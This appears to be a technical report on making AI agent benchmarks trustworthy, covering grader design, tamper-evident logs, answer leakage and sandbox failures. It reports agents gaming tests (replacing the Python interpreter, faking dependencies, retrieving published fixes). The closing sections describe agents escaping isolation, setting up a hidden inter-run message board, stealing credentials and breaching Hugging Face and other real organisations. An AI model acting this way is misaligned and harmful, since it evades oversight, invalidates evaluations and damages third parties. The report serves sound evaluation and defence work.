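Other reviews confirm that the older checks rejected successful runs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 23 runs that the original WebArena had marked as failures and found that five had succeeded. Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, under four set-ups. They found 9 to 14 missed successes in each, and counting these raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best set-up, successes rose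 from 51 to 63.

Neither review looked for failures that had been marked as successes. A reviewer checking an agent's claim that it finished a job needs to know how often that happens, and an 11% reduction in false negatives does not measure this.

WebArena-Verified also has a smaller set of difficult tasks, called Hard, whose size has changed. The paper describes 137 tasks, 83% fewer than the full benchmark, and reports that evaluation cost falls by the same percentage. The package ServiceNow released in 2026 has 258 tasks, 68% fewer than the full benchmark. Anyone reporting a score on Hard should therefore include the version number.

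### Backend state and the released evaluator

ServiceNow's paper describes the benchmark as able to "verify backend state for state-changing tasks", which suggests that it checks the site's stored data after the run. In the released software, `NetworkEventEvaluator` is the only component that inspects traces. It reads requests and response codes but does not query the shop's database.

The most likely explanation is that the paper treats an accepted data-changing request as evidence of the new state. ServiceNow may also have other evaluators, since its guide limits the statement about `NetworkEventEvaluator` to the "open-source build". Either way, a pass from the public package means the browser sent the right request and received the expected response code.

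A successful status code does not prove that the site changed as intended. A shop can return code 200 with an "out of stock" page, or send the same redirect whether it accepts or rejects a form. It can also accept an order and later fail to process it, or the agent may undo the change with another request.

Querying the stored data directly is better where the reviewer has access. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, checks the records and fields in its business software. Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 24 recorded WorkArena failures and found no wrong verdicts, though the sample is small and again covers only failures. On a self-hosted shop, the reviewer can query the cart table before resetting the site. On someone else's site, the best available evidence may be an order confirmation or the owner's records.

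A network trace also cannot show what was visible on the page. The limits ServiceNow lists include the page's appearance, whether particular text was present, the state of the page's scripts, and content that loads later. A full HAR file can partly help because it may contain the text the server sent, but a script or style rule could have hidden that text. The browser can also display a stored copy of a page without sending a request.

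### How a hash chain works

All these checks assume that nobody has altered the record. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash, as in the names of OpenHands' runtime images, is a short fingerprint of some data. With a good hash function, written H, the same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. In a hash chain, each event's hash also depends on the hash before it:

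h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is event number i, || means joining two pieces of data, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose the browser opens the product page, adds ten units to the cart by mistake and then opens the cart. Someone later changes the ten to a one in the record to hide the mistake. The four-character hashes below are invented; SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters.

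| Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| e_1: `GET /products/123` | h_1 = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e_2: `POST /cart`, quantity 10, later changed to 1 | h_2 = a94b | 51d8 |
| e_3: `GET /cart` | h_3 = 2f60 | e307 |

If the forger changes only the event, a reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 51d8 where the file has a94b. But a forger who can write to the whole file can also replace the second and third hashes, which makes the chain consistent again.

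Only a person or service that saved hash a94b or 2f60 before the change can expose it, and only if the forger can't replace the saved hash with one that matches the altered record. Saving 7c1e would not help, because it covers only the first event.

A forger can also cut off the end of the log. The first two events form a valid chain by themselves, so the outside holder should keep the number of events along with the latest hash, as *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, suggests sending the latest hash to storage that blocks later changes or to a public append-only log. A second folder on the operator's own server is weaker because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, readers of such a log must still trust the operator.

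Sending the hash out of the sandbox more often also protects more of the record. If the recorder sends it every minute, a program that takes over the sandbox can rewrite at most about the last minute of existing events without detection.

Hash chains can be compatible with redaction. In aiAuthZ, each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content after the retention period and reviewers can still verify the chain.

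### Events that nobody logged

A hash chain protects only the events recorded in it. If the recorder never logs the form submission, it calculates h_2 from the visit to the cart page, and the chain is still valid. A valid chain is therefore evidence of integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since it was written, but not of completeness, meaning that every relevant event is in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-based logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

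Zhao proves that integrity checks cannot detect actions that the recorder left out. For example, a log cannot settle the claim that the agent submitted no other form that day. The log and all its hashes would be the same whether the agent submitted no other form or submitted one that the recorder left out, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the recorder left out a form, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there was no other form, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

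One genuine entry for another form would contradict the claim. Supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have captured any such form, such as one from a proxy that all traffic must pass through.

Even an independent record can leave doubt about who acted. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth through a route that wasn't logged, the entry might have been lost from the log, or a person might have used the account. An unexplained form submission in a proxy log leaves the same doubt, and giving the agent a separate account would help to show who was responsible.

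Zhao's proof assumes that the agent's side may leave out actions but never invents them. When an agent says "I submitted the form", an invented action is the greater worry, because a false log entry would make unfinished work look finished.

### A second record outside the harness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of falsehood by adding a hash chain to the record kept by the coding agent Aider and making Aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 because the record was already false when Aider calculated the hashes. Earlier tamper-evident logs, including those of Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1999) and Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009), have the same limit. Dai and colleagues point out that such logs can show whether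 a stored record was later changed, but not whether it matched what happened.

They also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own record exposed all 28 falsehoods. Entries found only in the ledger pointed to omissions from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record pointed to inventions.

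In a more demanding test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms. The check for missing entries correctly flagged 15 unaltered records as incomplete, because SWE-agent, another coding agent, had rejected some of the model's replies and left them out.

Careful reading was much less effective. One model reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. These results strongly support comparing records mechanically with a second record. However, the runs were short coding tasks, and the main tests assumed an honest operator. For browsing, the ledger would also need to include the traffic between the browser and the websites.

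### What OpenHands provides

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including the August 2026 version of the OpenHands application. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Fourteen, including OpenHands, were on the lowest of five levels, which covers frameworks that keep no durable record or that rewrite or delete their records in normal use.

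This seems to conflict with the append-only event log described earlier. That log belongs to the SDK, so the application's grade may understate what an SDK user gets. But a log that only the harness writes would not get past the second level, even with a hash chain, because the third level requires a separate writer.

Developers can supply one by logging traffic at the model proxy and the decrypting egress proxy described earlier, provided that the sandbox cannot bypass either proxy or write to its logs. A script can then compare both logs with OpenHands' events. For the form, it should find a click in the event log and a matching POST in the egress log at nearly the same time.

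### Proof of what a website returned

A proxy log is convincing only to people who trust whoever runs the proxy. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't help, because the browser and the website share the keys that protect their messages. The browser's owner could therefore invent a response and encrypt it correctly.

TLSNotary changes the browser's side of the connection so that the owner no longer holds the complete keys. (TLS is the encryption used for secure web pages.) Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe how it works:

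1. The client, a program on the agent's side, opens a connection to the website together with a notary. Each holds part of the secret, and neither can complete the session alone.
2. They exchange data with the website through a joint calculation. Only the client can read the contents.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. The client gives a reviewer the parts that matter and can hide others, such as cookies. The reviewer checks them against the notary's signature and the website's identity.

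The website needs no changes. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the connection looks normal to the website, and that the reviewer can take the notary's place. *DECO* (2019), an earlier protocol of this kind, states the central guarantee that any response the client presents with a query must be the one the server gave to that query. With a separate notary, this guarantee holds only if the notary is honest, since a notary that conspires with the client could sign an invented session.

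In the shop example, TLSNotary could prove that the shop answered the form with "1 item added", but not that the answer was true or that the model read it. The agent's operator also decides which sessions to notarise and which proofs to hand over, so the operator could keep other forms hidden. Grigor and colleagues accept that they do not protect against an operator who suppresses results.

In tests on language model calls, a small call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly. The first notarised call took 2.46 seconds and the 32nd took 6.61, partly because the transcript had grown. The public notary used in the tests accepted at most 4 kilobytes sent and 16 received per session, and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes each way. Many web pages are larger, so the method suits a short confirmation better than a whole browsing session. It also has to be used during the session,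 because nobody can add the proof to an ordinary recording afterwards.

They also tested a proxy in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The proxy added at most about 20% to the time of a call, but it handles the call's contents unencrypted, so the user has to trust the hardware to keep them secret.

| Question | Recorder inside the sandbox | Decrypting proxy outside | TLSNotary |
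|---|---|---|---|
| Can a hostile program in the sandbox falsify a web response? | Yes | No, unless it breaks into the proxy | No, if the notary is honest |
| Can a request be missing? | Yes | Yes, if it bypasses the proxy | Yes, if nobody notarised it |
| Whom must the reviewer trust? | The operator and everything that can write to the record | The proxy's operator | The notary and the website |
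| Main cost | Little extra work | Setting up decryption and protecting private data | Delay, size limits and special software |

A developer checking their own agent should usually choose the proxy, since the developer runs it and has no reason to falsify its records. A client checking a contractor's agent needs evidence from someone the contractor does not control. For one disputed order, that could be a notarised confirmation or the shop's own record. To check that the agent placed no other orders, the client needs the shop's complete list of the account's orders, because a set of notarised responses could leave some out.

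## Building a repeatable benchmark environment

Comparing two benchmark scores assumes that both agents had the same task, which for a coding agent includes the environment it runs in. Two agents with the same bug report have different tasks if one has more memory, a newer library or access to a web page that contains the fix. Before comparing scores, a reader needs to know whether both agents had the same container image and package versions, repository state, processor and memory limits, time limits, network access and tools. Both runs must also use the same grader, the program that decides whether an agent succeeded.

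### One repair task, from image to final tests

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of software repair, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. As SWE-bench explains on its website, each task comes from a pull request that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. Suppose the maintainers of a public library once fixed a bug like the one in the running example, where the code could not read a certain file format. The bug becomes a task as follows:

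1. **Build the image.** The benchmark's developers take the repository as it was just before the fix and install it in a Docker image. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers: a base image with the language and its tools, an environment image with the repository's dependencies, and an instance image for the single task.
2. **Sort the tests.** The developers run the tests without the maintainers' fix and then with it. Fail-to-pass tests fail the first time and pass the second. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, and later reveal whether a repair has broken something else.
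3. **Run the agent.** The agent works in a container made from the image. According to the research group Epoch AI, it receives what a maintainer would have seen, namely the issue and the code before the fix.
4. **Save the patch.** When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness saves its changes as a patch, a text file of added and removed lines.
5. **Grade the patch.** The grader starts a new container from the same image, applies the patch, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The agent has solved the task only if the tests of both kinds pass.

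The developers should also grade the maintainers' own fix, which has to pass, and an empty patch, which has to fail.

Storing a built image preserves its package versions, which rebuilding from a recipe may not do, because the downloads it relies on can change or disappear. When Epoch AI built a public registry of SWE-bench images, it could no longer build four of the 2,294. If tasks are dropped, the percentage solved is calculated over a different set. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini (Epoch AI).

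Rebuilding images seldom changes a verdict. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) repeated 1,929 gradings of patches from a self-improving coding agent in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. Rebuilding the images changed 16 verdicts (0.83%), and the same version of the agent still came first. This is reassuring when agents' scores are far apart, but less so when they differ by one point.

Ding and colleagues also found that a grader can pass the maintainers' fix and still reject other correct ones. They graded patches offline, with only the packages that the maintainers' fix needed. Six of 15 previously accepted patches failed because they used other package versions, and all six passed once those versions were available. The researchers had picked tasks where this was likely, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

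### Grading where the agent has not been

The grader uses a new container because the agent controlled the old one. A test result depends on the language interpreter, the libraries, the configuration and the program that runs the tests, and an agent with a shell can change all of them.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, originally ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, showed that a scripted agent could pass the tests in that sandbox by replacing the Python interpreter, without editing any source code. Ordinary agents also benefited from changes outside their patches. When network rules blocked a download, several models faked the missing dependency. Their work passed in the original sandbox but failed in a clean container because the patch did not include the fake.

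Clean grading also protects agents that do nothing wrong. In one case Dan and colleagues describe, an agent set its changes aside with Git and then restored them. This left outdated compiled files behind, so the grader tested the old code.

A new container is only a partial defence, because the agent's code has to run in it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares where existing benchmarks run their grading and proposes a stricter design, SplitBench.

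| Where the tests run | Example | What the agent's work can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own container | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The tests, their tools and their output |
| A new container with the agent's patch | SWE-bench | The test output, from which the grader takes its verdict |
| A new container for each test, with the expected answers elsewhere | SplitBench | Only the values that the trusted grader checks |

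In SplitBench, a trusted program sends each test's input to the container and compares the returned output with an expected answer kept outside the container. For example, if the test input is a file in the new format, the container returns the data it read, and the trusted program checks whether the data is correct. Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design at a median cost of about $10 each, and the new graders agreed with the original ones on 98.7% of attempts. When Houlamy and colleagues had agents attack the converted tasks with full knowledge of the grading code, SplitBench rejected 75% of the attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

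Simpler measures provide much of the same protection. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, the grader copies one file and one directory from the agent's workspace into a clean copy of the workspace and ignores everything else. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds the program from the agent's source code, runs it under a user account that cannot read the expected results, and gives no credit if fewer tests run than the task specifies.

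A repeatable environment doesn't help if the tests are wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Many tests required details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete fixes. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text, and that solution had to pass the hidden tests. Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Agents may rarely submit such fixes, but the best system's score of 99.4% on this version does not prove that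 99.4% of its fixes are correct.

### Answers in the history and on the web

A benchmark made from public repositories has published solutions. An agent can find them on the web, or in the repository's history if the image includes commits made after the bug.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, which makes a coding agent, Jain had a second model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and had searched the Git history for it in 9%. Jain then closed both routes and ran the benchmarks again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports a similar repair to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a library.

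| Benchmark | Model | Answers reachable | Routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| Commit0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |

Leakage can change models' rankings as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, was level with GPT-5.4 until Jain closed the leakage routes, and then trailed it by 3.6 points.

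The drop in score does not measure how often agents looked up answers. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Blocking web access also removes documentation that a developer would normally use, which may account for part of the drop.

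The Commit0 scores Neubig lists are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that they come from only 16 tasks. If so, GPT-5.2-Codex's score fell by two tasks and MiniMax-M2.5's by five. MiniMax-M2.5's average runtime also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect from an agent that now had to write the code itself. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the leak with a tool that groups similar actions from many runs, which revealed an unusual cluster of commands for reading Git history.

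The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Poolside found that all four agentic benchmarks it used leaked answers to some degree. Leaks also affect training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, when trained on the faulty SWE-bench images, tended to search the Git history for later commits. SWE-bench has since removed future commits from its images, but older copies are still in use, including those Jain had downloaded.

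A benchmark can hide a repository's Git history from the agent in several ways. OpenHands now makes a shallow clone, which contains only the latest commit. Cursor deletes the `.git` directory, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original history only for grading.

Cursor blocks all network access except to package registries, but the agent may still be able to download a later version of the library with the bug already fixed. Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only its model, then reopen the network for grading because some tasks need downloads at that stage. Their stricter rule makes the agent's work less realistic because it cannot install anything new, which the agent in the running example has to do.

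Neither repair removes answers that the model memorised in training, and only tasks written after training or kept private avoid that.

### Memory, processors and time

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* provides the clearest evidence that resource limits change scores. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed from those on the public leaderboard. The benchmark specifies one amount of memory and processors for each task, but container software needs both a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's system used the specified amount for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the specified amount.

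Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings, three of which are shown here.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the specified amount mostly prevented infrastructure errors in runs that would have failed the task anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so most of the gain came from methods that had not fitted in memory before. On one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves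 with Python's standard library. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to those that make good use of heavy tools.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount and the kill limit, and doubting score differences of less than 3 points unless the test setups match.

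More processors can also cause failures. In SWE-Bench Pro, the test runner `pytest` set its number of parallel workers from the machine's processor count. On large servers it started up to 128 workers for small test files and crashed without running a test, so Dan and colleagues limited it to four workers.

A benchmark with a time limit needs a rule for grading unfinished work. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those patches passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score by about 10 percentage points.

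Scores vary even when all these settings stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) covers 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two harnesses. The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

### A score belongs to a model and a harness

OpenHands' 2025 redesign shows how a harness can affect a comparison of models. In the SWE-bench Verified results from Wang and colleagues given earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.0% in both versions, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.6% in V0 and 72.8% in V1. The older model therefore ranked above the newer one in V0 but below it in V1. Sonnet 4.5's deficit in V0 is small enough to be chance, but its 8.2-point gain from V0 to V1 is larger than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs.

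Harnesses do not always matter this much. Dan and colleagues ran three openly available models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models solved nearly every task, so their scores could differ little between harnesses. Inkling's scores varied by 7.5 points. Token use also depended on the harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, which stops any command after 30 seconds.

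Some runs failed because the Pi and OpenCode harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node.js from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed. Grading in a clean container might have prevented this, but Dan and colleagues graded these runs in the agent's container.

### OpenHands as a common harness

Researchers can compare models by keeping the harness the same, and OpenHands has been used this way since its first paper. In 2024, Wang and colleagues connected it to 15 benchmarks: seven for software, including SWE-bench; two for web browsing, including WebArena; and six for other skills, such as answering research questions. OpenHands could add its own server to any Docker image, so it could run in an environment that a benchmark's developers had already prepared.

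Slow evaluation was an early obstacle. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, reported that one SWE-bench task could take ten minutes, so running 300 in sequence took two days. The company built a service that ran many sandboxes in parallel and made evaluation at least 30 times faster.

Each benchmark also required its own packages. Because V0 kept the agent, the applications and the evaluation code in one repository, these packages caused version conflicts and made the main application heavier and less stable. In V1, the developers moved the benchmarks to a separate repository that uses the SDK as any other program would.

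That repository now supplies the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard. Its developers chose five areas of work after looking at what people used OpenHands Cloud for, and picked a benchmark for each (OpenHands). SWE-bench Verified covers bug fixing, Commit0 covers writing code from scratch, SWE-bench Multimodal covers web interfaces, SWT-Bench covers writing tests, and GAIA covers finding information. The index also reports cost and runtime (Michelini and Neubig, *The OpenHands Index*), and it publishes a full record of every run, which made it possible to discover the Commit0 leak.

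The harness has changed somewhat, however. A 2 June 2026 snapshot of the index on Hugging Face lists the SDK version used for each model, ranging from 1.8.3 to 1.18.1. Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 3.7 points but ran on a newer version, so the gap may be partly due to the SDK. Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ran on the same version and are easier to compare. The snapshot has a fixed revision name, so anyone citing a score can point to the exact table.

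A shared harness may also suit some models better than others. A company choosing a finished product should test each model in the harness it will use, even though it will learn less about the models themselves.

### Live websites, copies and saved pages

A container can preserve a repository, but a web task also depends on the website. Testers can use the live site, host a copy of it, build an imitation or serve saved responses.

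| Environment | Gain in repeatability | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|
| Live website | None, since content and layout can change at any time | None |
| Self-hosted copy, as in WebArena | The same software and data, which the tester can reset | No bot checks, little delay and no new content |
| Deterministic replica, as in REAL | The same actions always have the same result | Only the functions that the developers built |
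| Saved responses | The same reply to each recorded request | No new searches, logins or orders |

Users will want to know whether an agent can handle the expired logins, cookie notices, slow pages and bot checks on live sites. But an agent tested on a live site can place a real order. If a bot check blocks one agent and not another, the difference may reflect their network addresses more than their abilities, and a price that changes overnight can make a correct answer wrong. GAIA sends agents to the open web, so GAIA scores in the OpenHands Index can change even if the model and SDK do not.

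A tester who uses a self-hosted copy has to restore its stored data before each run, or one agent's purchases will still be in the next agent's cart. The copy also has to remain available. One team couldn't use 23 WebArena tasks because of the missing Wikipedia data mentioned earlier.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) shows that self-hosted software can give highly repeatable results. It contains 200 open-source web applications, each with a known bug, and blocks outbound traffic. An AI agent tests each repair by using the application in a browser. In three rounds over all 200 applications, one such agent passed the correct version 99.8% of the time and the faulty version 0.2% of the time.

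REAL, a benchmark from 2025, has 112 tasks on 11 imitations of well-known websites, including a shop and an email service. For tasks that change something, a program compares the site's final state with the expected one. The benchmark's developers control every page, so redesigns and other visitors can't affect the result. However, an agent may try a reasonable route that works on the original site but is missing from the imitation.

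Saved responses take the least work and suit the documentation lookup in the running example. The tester records the pages once, for instance in a HAR file, and a local server returns them in every later run. If the agent follows a link to an unrecorded page, the server should return a distinctive error so the tester can tell a gap in the recording from a mistake by the agent.

For most comparisons, a self-hosted copy or replica is the best main test, with artificial delays and expiring logins added where they matter. A smaller live test can measure how much performance drops on real sites. The two results should be reported separately, because an average of them would be neither repeatable nor realistic.

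### Shared task formats

Every benchmark used to need its own code to start tasks, connect agents and collect scores. A shared format lets people write that code once.

Harbor is the most widely used format in the work described here. A Harbor task bundles the instructions, the container environment and the tests, and any supported agent can attempt it. Terminal-Bench 2.0, *AutoformBench* and SWE-Bench Pro V2 use Harbor. Google moved its Android Bench to the format in July 2026, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026).

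CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) is a broader standard proposed in 2026. It builds on MCP and on Gym, an older interface in which a program resets an environment and then acts in it step by step. Developers would wrap their benchmark once, and any harness that supports CUBE could run it. The proposal also includes a searchable registry of wrapped benchmarks.

A shared format makes benchmarks easier to run, but it does not by itself make their scores comparable. Two benchmarks that use the Harbor format have very different protection against tampering, because Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the agent's container and DeepSWE runs them in a separate one. Anthropic's memory problem also arose with a benchmark that already specified its resources.

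### What to publish with a score

A reader should be able to repeat the run or see why another result differs. The entries below describe an invented run.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and tasks | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks, none skipped |
| Images | A list of content hashes, with the images stored publicly |
| Repository state | One commit, with no later history |
| Memory | 4 gigabytes guaranteed, container killed at 12 |
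| Processors | 4, with at most 4 parallel test workers |
| Time | 10 minutes per command and 50 per task; unfinished patches graded |
| Network | Open during set-up, only the model during the run, off during grading |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting |
| Harness | OpenHands SDK version, list of tools, instructions to the agent |
| Website, if any | Self-hosted copy, version and reset method |
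| Grader | Version, run in a new container; reference fixes pass and empty patches fail |
| Repeats | 5 runs: mean, lowest and highest score |
| Infrastructure errors | 4 of 2,500 attempts, each counted as a failure |
| Search for leaked answers | Method used, number of runs flagged, score without them |
| Cost and runtime | Median per task |
| Records | Patches, test output and event logs, with secrets removed |

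If space is short, the table can go in an appendix or a separate file with the results, but the model, harness and benchmark version should always appear next to the score. Published event logs can contain solutions that later models learn in training. A benchmark's maintainers can reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private and giving outside reviewers access to the logs from those tasks on request.

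## Testing whether the sandbox holds

A sandbox can fail even with a strong isolation mechanism and sensible network rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation. The agents in Anthropic's tests used an internet connection that nobody knew was open, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

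These evaluations measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so they are more dangerous than ordinary bug-fixing. The testers also switch off the safeguards that block such work in released products, to measure the model itself. But developers of ordinary coding agents also rely on the kinds of parts that failed, which included a package server, a prompt, a network setting and an alert that nobody acted on.

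### OpenAI's intended isolation

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an environment that gave each run its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Separate controls governed network access. The containers were not supposed to contact public package registries, and instead installed packages from Artifactory, a package server OpenAI ran internally. Some runs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

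This was a reasonable design, similar to the package allowlists recommended earlier. Its weakness was that every container could reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch an address of its choice therefore had internet access, whatever the container's own rules were. Many runs also shared one Artifactory credential, which let agents write files there as well as download packages.

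### Warning signs from May to July

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. It tried to reach the files through an Artifactory server and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Agents in other runs soon found such notes and added their own, so runs that should have been separate could now exchange messages.

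By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

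It continued until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

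The repairs dealt with the flaws responders had found. But they left the containers connected to a server that was connected to the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to reopen the same route.

### From internet access to disclosure

Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory server and start a new message board |
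| 9 | Two agents separately take control of the virtual machine around their sandbox; network controls refuse one agent's attempt to connect, and it gets out through Artifactory |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set and shares them on the message board |
| 11–13 | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories |
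| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks and had inferred that Hugging Face might host them. An unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

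OpenAI's staff did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, they contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from the agents' unrelated attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The models ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, including the filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests and the automatic review of commands. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using Codex's harness and standing instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, and that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The people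 who ran these tests already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and the on-call staff had decided against that in June.

### An environment left online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

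All six runs used environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent breaks into a fictional target to retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet.

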